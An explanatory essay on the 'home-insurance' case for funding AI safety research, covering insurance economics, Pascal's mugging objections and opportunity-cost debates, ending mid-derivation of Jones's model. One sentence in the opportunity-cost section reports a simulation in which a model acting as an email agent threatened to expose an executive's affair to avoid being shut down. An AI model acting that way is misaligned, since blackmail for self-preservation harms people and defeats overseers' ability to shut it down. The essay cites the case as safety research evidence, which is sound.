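# The home-insurance argument for AI safety research

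## The argument as first made, and how home insurance works

The home-insurance argument is a short case for funding AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house is likely to burn. By the same reasoning, a society can pay for some safety research without believing that an AI catastrophe is likely. The argument appears in this form, in one sentence, on the Future of Life Institute's page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute is a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

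The original argument is that to justify a modest investment in safety research, "people don't need to be convinced that risks are high ...". In the same way, a "non-negligible probability of the home burning down" is enough to justify a modest investment in home insurance.

The sentence appears under the heading "Controversy Myths", on a page that lists misconceptions and corrects them. The misconception here is that support for safety research is "hugely controversial", and the correction is that people who disagree widely about the size of the risk can still agree on a small budget. The sentence gives no evidence that the risk is real. Reasons to think so appear elsewhere on the page: no law of physics rules out machines more intelligent than people, and a very capable system whose goals differ from ours could do great harm without malice. A reader who rejects those reasons and thinks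 the risk is practically zero has no reason to accept the sentence about insurance either.

The page doesn't give a number for "non-negligible", which most naturally means a risk large enough to affect a decision. According to a nearby passage on timelines, it is smart to start safety research now as long as people are "not 100% sure" that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. Taken literally, this much lower threshold would justify research at any probability of arrival above zero. The insurance sentence requires a larger risk, which makes it easier to defend.

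### Date, author and setting

The sentence appears on two pages of the institute's website, with different dates. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the whole myths text, is dated 14 November 2015 in the institute's archive, *Our content*. The separate myths page is dated 7 August 2016. August 2016 is the date to use, because in the *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) the institute announced the myths page as a new feature, which Tegmark had created as part of his talk at that month's Effective Altruism Global conference in Berkeley. Somebody must have added the text to the older page then or later. That page was still being edited long after it first appeared, since its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference and a book that Tegmark published in 2017.

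Tegmark's authorship also explains why the page later uses the first person when sympathising with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The same remark appears a year later in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). The book also repeats the insurance sentence under the same heading, changing only the punctuation, but revises the surrounding text. A guess about the media's part in the quarrel became "my personal analysis", and the median forecast for human-level AI in one poll of researchers changed from 2045 to 2055.

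Tegmark had earlier reached the same conclusion without the insurance comparison. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) listed several of the same misconceptions but used fire extinguishers and fire safety codes as its comparison. The institute's *AI FAQ* (October 2015) stated that nobody yet knew whether AI would turn out more like the internet, with relatively small risks, or more like nuclear technology, and that research into the question was warranted.

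The poll came from a conference the institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), those attending included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, writers of the standard AI textbook, economists, lawyers, and Elon Musk, who spoke in a session on whether AI could improve itself explosively. Ten days after the conference ended, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. The institute then invited researchers to apply for grants, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

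Those sums give some idea of what "modest" meant. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the existing groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each, so Musk's single gift equaled about five years of their combined budgets.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster technological progress, had described the new interest in AI safety as "Luddite-induced paranoia". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) that the aim was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". In June 2016 ITIF (2016) published its own list of AI myths, warning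 that they could inspire fears that hold the technology back. Tegmark's list followed two months later, and its section on controversy opens with the charge of Luddism. The timing suggests that it was a reply, though the page does not name ITIF.

This quarrel explains why the argument's proposal is so modest. The institute's older page describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom people manage it with. It says the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research. The premium in the argument was money for researchers, and no company had to stop anything. The institute called for a pause and a ban only years later.

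### Earlier reasoning about catastrophes

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had made a similar case about other dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, Posner argued that four risks (asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism) all deserved more thought and response than they were getting, and that they could be assessed with a simple cost-benefit framework.

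Posner illustrated the method with a simple example in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, an op-ed for Project Syndicate. Suppose that a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 strikes once every hundred years and kills 250,000 people. That averages 2,500 deaths a year. If warning systems and public education could cut the toll substantially at moderate cost, they are worth buying, even though a tsunami is unlikely next year. An article on Posner and asteroids in Reason, a libertarian magazine, added that people already behave this way. Americans pay for lightning rods even though their yearly chance of being killed by lightning is about 1 in 6.5 million.

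None of this is strictly insurance. Posner calculates expected value by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results, and his remedies reduce the harm itself. A later paper on existential risk, *Big bang, low bar* (2023), offers its title as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. But the insurance sentence is about paying for a particular remedy, which is a bigger step than taking a risk seriously.

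### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is non-negligible.
2. The loss would be very large.
3. The research costs little by comparison.
4. The research protects, by making the loss less likely or less severe.

Tegmark states that the risk is non-negligible and the cost is modest, and he uses the burning house to represent the size of the loss. He doesn't mention protection, presumably because a home insurer is bound by contract to pay, but research comes with no such contract.

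In 2017 the institute published *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), a collection of interviews about a related principle, that efforts to reduce AI risks should be in proportion to the risks' expected impact. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, said that researchers differed over how big the risk was but that he was "quite certain it's not zero", and that part of the field should therefore take it seriously. This is the insurance argument, though he didn't call it that. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the principle left out whether anyone could make progress. Attention, he said, "should be proportional to the expected usefulness of the attention", so a smaller risk can deserve more of it than a larger one. Soares believed the danger from AI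 to be serious. His objection also applies to the insurance sentence, because "non-negligible" describes the risk but not what the money would do about it.

### What a homeowner should pay

Suppose 10,000 people each own a $400,000 house, and each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. About ten will burn, at a cost of about $4 million. An insurer that covers all of them must collect about $400 from each owner to cover the losses, plus enough to pay its staff and make a profit. Buying home insurance therefore has a negative expected value in dollars for the average owner.

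People buy home insurance because they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. For them, a loss twice as large hurts more than twice as much. Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts wealth into well-being. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every halving of wealth hurts equally, whether a person falls from $500,000 to $250,000 or from $2,000 to $1,000.

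Take an owner with $500,000 in all, of which the house makes up $400,000. A fire would leave her with $100,000. The highest premium *m* that she should pay for full cover is the one that makes her exactly as well off with the policy as without it:

ln(500,000 − *m*) = 0.999 × ln(500,000) + 0.001 × ln(100,000)

The solution is about $804, roughly twice the expected loss of $400. Any price between these two amounts leaves both the owner and the insurer better off, which is why a market for home insurance exists.

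The size of the gap depends on how risk-averse the owner is. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. Elm Wealth (2025), an investment firm, used 3 for a family choosing home insurance and described that as typical but on the conservative side. The table applies both values to the same house.

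| Yearly chance of fire | Expected loss | Highest premium, coefficient 1 | Highest premium, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $400 | $804 | $5,894 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 | $80 | $599 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $6.00 |

Risk aversion raises the most the owner should pay by a factor of about 2 in one column and about 15 in the other. That factor hardly changes as the fire becomes less likely, so the justified premium falls almost in proportion to the risk. If the chance of a fire is one in a million, the owner with logarithmic utility should pay no more than about 80 cents, even though a fire would still destroy 80 per cent of her wealth.

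So no fixed probability separates negligible risks from the rest, because the threshold depends on the price of covering the risk. For this owner, a policy that costs $100 a year isn't worth buying if the risk is below about 1 in 8,000, but one that costs 50 cents a year is worth buying even for a risk of one in a million. The words "modest" and "non-negligible" in Tegmark's sentence therefore have to be judged together. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is very small can consistently support a budget of a few million dollars and oppose one of many billions. How much society should spend is a separate question, which depends largely on what else the money could be used for.

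### Insurance and prevention

Home insurance pays the owner after a fire but does nothing to stop one. Safety research is supposed to prevent harm, and for the worst outcomes it has to, because after extinction no one would be left to compensate. Humanity also can't pool its risk with 9,999 others, as a homeowner can.

Tegmark's other comparisons fit the case better. Fire extinguishers and safety codes reduce the harm from fires. In *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a Vice interview about his book, he called his approach "safety engineering" and pointed to how NASA worked through everything that could go wrong before it sent astronauts to the moon. With technology as powerful as nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, he said, "we don't want to learn from mistakes anymore."

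The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with risk in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance pays the owner after a loss. Self-insurance is the owner's spending to make a loss smaller, such as on a sprinkler that confines a fire to one room. Self-protection is spending to make a loss less likely, such as on safer wiring. Most AI safety research is self-protection, though plans for containing a system that has already gone wrong are closer to self-insurance.

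The same owner should accept an insurance policy that costs $600 a year, since her limit is $804. But a device that costs $600 a year and makes fires less likely is worth buying only if it removes at least about three quarters of the risk, which would lower the yearly chance of fire from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000. If it removes half the risk, it is worth only about $401 a year to her, and she should refuse it. A device that removes 1 per cent of the risk is worth about $8 a year.

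With full insurance, then, the only probability the buyer has to know is the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if nothing further is done. With prevention, she must also know how much of that risk her spending would remove. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the probability of making a difference, which is the chance that the research prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The case for the research is weak if it removes a millionth of a 10 per cent baseline risk, but may be strong if it removes a tenth of a 1 per cent risk. The price of prevention also varies. Fortune (2023) reported that homeowners can lower their wildfire risk fairly cheaply by pruning the plants near the house, while replacing a wooden exterior with fire-proof brick can cost upward of $60,000. Even if brick eliminated the risk of fire, the owner in the example would need about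 75 years to recover $60,000, before counting interest.

Risk aversion makes people want insurance more reliably than it makes them want prevention. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985) that a more risk-averse person will spend more to make a loss smaller but may spend less to make it less likely. Prevention can fail, and an owner who buys the device and still has a fire is left with $99,400 instead of $100,000, so she is poorer when money matters most to her. In the house example, the probability of fire is low, so this effect is slight and risk aversion still favours the device. An owner who cared only about averages would refuse to pay $600 even for a device that prevented every fire. At high probabilities, the effect can make a risk-averse owner willing to pay less than one who cares only about averages. Suppose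 the house has a 90 per cent chance of burning and a safety measure would cut that to 80 per cent. An owner who cares only about averages should pay up to $40,000 for it. The owner with logarithmic utility should pay no more than about $17,500, because she will probably lose the house anyway and will need the money.

If people would survive an AI catastrophe, someone who thinks it very likely and expects safety research to lower the odds only a little cannot justify the spending by caution alone, because a cautious person might save the resources for the aftermath. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the savings.

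The example is hard to apply to human extinction, though, because the owner keeps $100,000 after a fire. If she kept nothing, her logarithmic utility would fall to minus infinity, and any chance of fire, even one in a trillion, would justify paying almost everything she owned for insurance. Hardly anyone would accept that, so applying the example to extinction requires putting a finite value on the loss. But if that value is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to oblige people to pay, which is the basis of the objection known as Pascal's mugging.

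## The Pascal's mugging objection and the replies to it

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about people who decide by expected value. If a big enough payoff can make up for any improbability, a stranger can take their money by promising them enough. Critics of spending on AI safety say its supporters are in the victim's position, because they pay for a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of future lives.

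The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too long to write out. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

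Yudkowsky worried that bigger threats don't become less believable fast enough to offset the larger number of victims. Under a standard formal rule for assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest description gets longer, but 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe. The probability that the stranger is telling the truth is tiny, yet multiplying it by the number of victims still gives a number that is practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky offered the case as an unsolved problem, not as an argument for paying, and was concerned that an AI built to follow the calculation strictly would hand over the money.

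Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the concept of existential risk, gave a version with simpler arithmetic in his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would come back with 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would come back with 20,000, because he probably doesn't have that much. The mugger can't persuade Pascal by promising more as long as Pascal's doubts grow with the size of the promise.

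The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise he made, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. From then on the mugger can raise his offer without lowering the odds. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of them:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

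Pascal expects to come out 99 happy days ahead, can find no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over the wallet.

The result depends on Pascal's values. He is not risk-averse, and for him 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. He could refuse if he put a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, but then, beyond some point, saving more lives would count for almost nothing. He could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but then he might ignore a large risk because it is made up of many small ones. Nobody has found a rule that lets Pascal refuse without strange consequences in other cases.

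### Matthews's charge and the replies

The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the puzzle into the public argument about AI. In the summer of 2015 he attended a conference at Google on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. His Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), reported that several people there had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. People commonly responded to his doubts by saying that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighed work on poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it (reprinted in Ball, 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*). Matthews replied that the same logic would oblige people to give $10 to a wizard who said that only his spell could prevent human extinction.

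The figure of 10⁵² lives was Bostrom's, for a future in which people travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers. Bostrom had calculated that even if this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than that.)

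Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to Yudkowsky's institute might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, saving 10³⁵ lives on average, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁵, saving a ten-trillionth of one life. He didn't believe anyone knew enough to say which.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people do know. He read the smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶ and made up a story to show how small that is. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, all while Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in the 2016 election and he wins the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the probability of success that Matthews was prepared to treat as realistic.

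That rules out 10⁻⁶⁶, but Matthews's larger number, 10⁻¹⁷, is still smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger. To answer the objection, supporters of the research need a positive reason to think the true number is much higher. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey (2015) tried to give one. He argued that Matthews had only raised doubts about whether AI was possible and whether it could dominate people, and that someone who is merely uncertain about such questions should give them probabilities nearer to 50 per cent than to zero. This may be right for each question on its own. But a donor needs all the answers to be favourable and also needs the $1,000 to make a difference, and the probability of all these together can be very small.

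Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, gave actual numbers. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, disputed Matthews's claim that computer scientists had talked one another into the cause, since its early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers. In a companion post he set out what someone in the field might believe:

- There is a 10 per cent chance that people will create a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) within 100 years.
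- There is a 30 per cent chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem.
- A team of five, working on it for their whole careers, would supply a hundredth of that 30 per cent.

Multiplying these gives the team a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference, or 0.006 per cent for each member, which is about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin was happy for people to argue that the numbers were too optimistic, but not to dismiss the work as a mugging, because odds like these are common in scientific research and political campaigning. Nobody calls volunteering in an American presidential campaign a mugging, though Wiblin had earlier estimated that a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result.

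*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed one in a million as a safe threshold, at or above which the worry about muggings does not apply. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. The essay also describes how cut-offs can mislead when a small risk is repeated. Crossing one road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of perhaps 8 in a million, so a pedestrian using a slightly higher cut-off would ignore the risk at each crossing, although it adds up over a lifetime.

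The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested in a comment on the essay that the size of a probability matters less than the evidence for it. If astronomers showed through long observation that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction by asteroid, Chappell would accept that number. He would distrust a probability that someone had more or less invented and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This is close to Matthews's complaint. Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 is large enough to pass a test based on size, but it does poorly on Chappell's test because it rests on three guesses.

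Matthews (2026) returned to the subject in April 2026, by which time he worked for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. He says his error was dismissing the possibility that AI would become hugely important, not failing to adopt other people's exact assessment of its dangers. He had assumed that mainstream scientists and financial institutions would be preparing if the matter were serious, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He doesn't mention Pascal's mugging in the essay or endorse paying for minute chances of vast payoffs. The essay does remove one reason for thinking the probabilities are minute, because several people he met in 2015 went on to have great influence over AI, but that influence may not have made a catastrophe less likely.

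### How low the bar can be

The Pascal's mugging objection applies much better to some of what Matthews heard at the conference than to Tegmark's sentence about insurance. Tegmark did not multiply a tiny probability by 10⁵² lives. At the mugger's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the homeowner with logarithmic utility would pay less than a ten-billionth of a dollar for fire insurance. The remark on the same page about being "not 100% sure" is more vulnerable to the objection, because Pascal is not 100% sure that the mugger is lying either.

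Limiting the argument to "non-negligible" risks excludes Pascal's mugging cases, but it assumes that the risk from AI is non-negligible, which a sceptic denies. Proponents need to say how large a risk must be to count and give a reason for thinking that the risk from AI is larger than that.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price suggested a level of acceptable risk in *Big bang, low bar*. After the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven were lost in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, though engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price wanted a much lower risk and chose commercial aviation as his benchmark, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He called this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk. It is even cruder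 than it looks because AI has nothing that corresponds to a flight, and a risk of 1 in 10 million per year is a very different standard from the same risk each time a company trains a new system.

Price also argued that those who want to dismiss an extinction risk bear the greater burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. Criminal courts likewise require more proof from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

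On its own, this rule would help the mugger, who could also demand that Pascal prove him a liar. Price acknowledged this difficulty but replied that people must rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny" anyway. Expertise does distinguish a computer scientist like Stuart Russell from the mugger. It doesn't settle how likely the risk is, because, as Price says, there are major figures on both sides, though surveys of AI researchers tend to produce estimates in whole percentages rather than millionths.

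In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell (2026) addressed people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and tried to assume as little as possible. He argued that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concluded that a 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of a technology that people might not survive is a credible near-term risk, and that such risks call for urgent investigation and precautions.

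One commenter rejected the 1 per cent figure, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with strong evidence. The commenter thought language models did not provide such evidence, because they could not work out what they lacked and then learn it efficiently. The commenter added that computing had also seemed to be moving fast in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's planned computer, but the first general-purpose electronic computer took another century.

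Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade of startling progress, when some experts already expect it, than in one picked at random. He thought it incredible to deny that the present would be among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. Chappell's argument is the stronger one. A starting estimate that ignores what is happening in the decade in question is much like the attitude that Matthews says misled him in 2015. Someone who rejects 1 per cent as too high also claims to be more than 99 per cent sure about the future of a fast-moving technology, and that claim needs an argument too.

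But Chappell's 1 per cent is the chance that the technology arrives. The baseline risk is that figure multiplied by the chance that the technology then causes a catastrophe, which Chappell leaves open. If that chance is one in ten, the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000. The commenter also objected that researchers cannot usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet, which would apply even if everyone agreed on these numbers.

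### Baseline risk and the probability of making a difference

Price's statement that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny is a common answer to the mugging charge, but it is about the baseline risk, often called "p(doom)". In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) explained why that is the wrong probability. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance he can do this is 1 in a bajillion, but he points out that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin.

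If you go by expected value, you should pay the stranger, because his offer saves five people from hell on average. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. Nobody would find that convincing, because although the danger is real and large, giving him your wallet almost certainly does nothing about it. The case is a mugging because paying is so unlikely to make a difference, and a high baseline risk doesn't make it more likely to.

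Thornley nevertheless thinks that AI safety work passes the test, because the situation is still open and any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, since nearly everyone is a few acquaintances away from powerful people and hardly anyone influences their decisions. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a rough model to estimate that one additional career reduces existential risk by about 49 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. That is close to Wiblin's figure and well above one in a million. However, the paper calls its model extremely naive, and the model assumes that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent. Some people who accept a figure of this size still think it too small to justify giving up a career, though they would vote on worse odds because voting takes so little effort.

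Tegmark's sentence concerns a society's budget, and a society's effort is more likely to make the difference than one person's. On Wiblin's assumptions, the whole effort has a 3 per cent chance of doing so (10 per cent times 30 per cent), which is 500 times the chance of one researcher on the team of five. Several readers replied to Thornley that a government can reasonably presume that a serious effort could reduce a large risk, whereas one person choosing a career can't presume the same about her own work. One of them changed the coin story so that a bajillion people could each act, with the small effects adding up to a near-certain rescue. In that case it would be absurd for each of them to refuse because one contribution was too small to matter.

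But the small chances have to add up, and in the original story they don't. Either the stranger can control the coin or he can't, and giving him a million wallets doesn't make him more likely to be honest. AI safety research resembles both voting and the mugging. One more researcher may supply the missing idea, much as one more vote may decide an election. But if the problem can't be solved in time, or the whole field is working on the wrong thing, all the researchers fail together. In Wiblin's example, there is a 30 per cent chance that the problem can be solved, so the whole programme's chance of success can't exceed 30 per cent, however many people join.

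Another reader pointed out that the stranger in the coin story either helps or does nothing, whereas work on AI safety can make things worse. Many people in the field think that some respected projects increase the risk of catastrophe, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted this point and replied that anyone entering the field should consider both the chance of causing a catastrophe and the chance of averting one.

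Matthews had made a similar objection in 2015, when he wrote that more AI research might bring the apocalypse closer. Carey answered that safety work also includes forecasting, strategy and talking to politicians, and that it would be odd if all of these increased the danger. That is a fair defence of the field as a whole, but a donor can't use it to judge whether a particular project helps. Chris Olah, one of the people whose careers Matthews now admires, more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks. He also co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems. People who worry about AI disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

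Suppose that a project has a 6 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 4 in 100,000 chance of causing one. On balance it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2 in 100,000, and a fairly small error in either estimate could reverse that. Home insurance does not have this problem, because paying the premium cannot cause a fire. Pointing to the 10⁵² people who might live in the future does not solve the project's problem, because that number would multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

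## The opportunity-cost objection and the size of the premium

A homeowner who pays $804 for fire insurance can't spend that money on anything else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the money. Someone can agree that AI is dangerous and that research might help, but still think the money and researchers would do more good elsewhere. A related complaint is that talk of extinction may distract people from the harm AI already does.

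### Money and researchers

Evans (2015) argued in *The Great AI Swindle* that there were "many other more pressing and more probable risks" this century, and that a clutch of new organisations was diverting philanthropy from more deserving causes. He did not deny that superintelligent machines could be dangerous. Matthews made much the same complaint that year on behalf of the global poor. Evans's objection is a reason to compare AI safety with other causes, but he doesn't say which causes are more deserving or estimate what a donation to either would achieve.

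Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (February 2015) that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (*Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). A year later, he told a conference that he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to join one (Fortune, 2016). His position is therefore compatible with a modest research budget.

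Ng's argument depends on the danger being remote, which has become less plausible. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task by 2059. Researchers can also now study real systems. In one simulation run by the AI company Anthropic, a model acting as a corporate email agent threatened to reveal an executive's affair after finding that he planned to shut it down. Evans's objection depends less on timing, because of Soares's point that attention should depend on usefulness as well as danger.

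Calling the risk non-negligible does not answer Evans, because many risks are non-negligible. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. A homeowner likewise faces floods, burglary, illness and car crashes, and buying every policy on offer might leave her little to live on. She has to rank them, and when the money goes to prevention, the ranking depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

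A much smaller risk can do better on that test. The economist Judith Chevalier gives the example of asteroids in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on the Jones model discussed below. She reports that the yearly chance of a strike that might end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000. Yet the United States spent almost $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's rough guess is that the programme has permanently halved the risk of a devastating strike, but nobody can make a comparable claim for AI safety research.

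How much this objection matters depends on whose resources are being used. A foundation with a fixed budget, or a researcher with one career, has to give up one cause to serve another. A government can raise taxes or borrow, so Shulman and Thornley want it to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, without choosing between vaccines and AI research. Evans was writing about philanthropy, where his objection is strongest. Tegmark's sentence is about what a society should invest, where the main alternative is ordinary consumption.

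### Attention

Attention is harder to expand than a budget, since a legislature has only so many hours. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than the biased or harmful products they already sell.

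The writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), called worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. He would rather people worried about employers replacing workers with AI that can't do their jobs, and about what happens when the investment bubble bursts. But he also thinks that current techniques will not lead to intelligence. If he is right, the risk is negligible and the insurance argument fails at its first premise, whether or not the worry is a distraction. The distraction charge matters separately only if the risk is real.

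Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether one worry displaces another in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing style.

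The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, readers of these headlines rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no significant change in this rating. Across all groups in that study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

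This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't show that, because they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Nature's complaint was also about what experts and governments discuss, and a minister may have time for only one AI bill even if headlines don't distract them.

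Extinction may also be a poor subject for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. This suggests that some of the effort spent publicising extinction would achieve more elsewhere, although a theme that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out the others.

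### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the premium. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. He was struck that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to COVID-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

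In the model, society divides its income between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which is spending that reduces the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Society chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here u(*c*) is the well-being people get from consumption now, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as mitigation spending *x* rises. *V* is the well-being they can expect from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending more on mitigation reduces people's well-being now but raises the chance that they survive to enjoy *V*.

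The best choice satisfies what economists call a first-order condition, meaning that moving one more dollar in either direction would bring no gain:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

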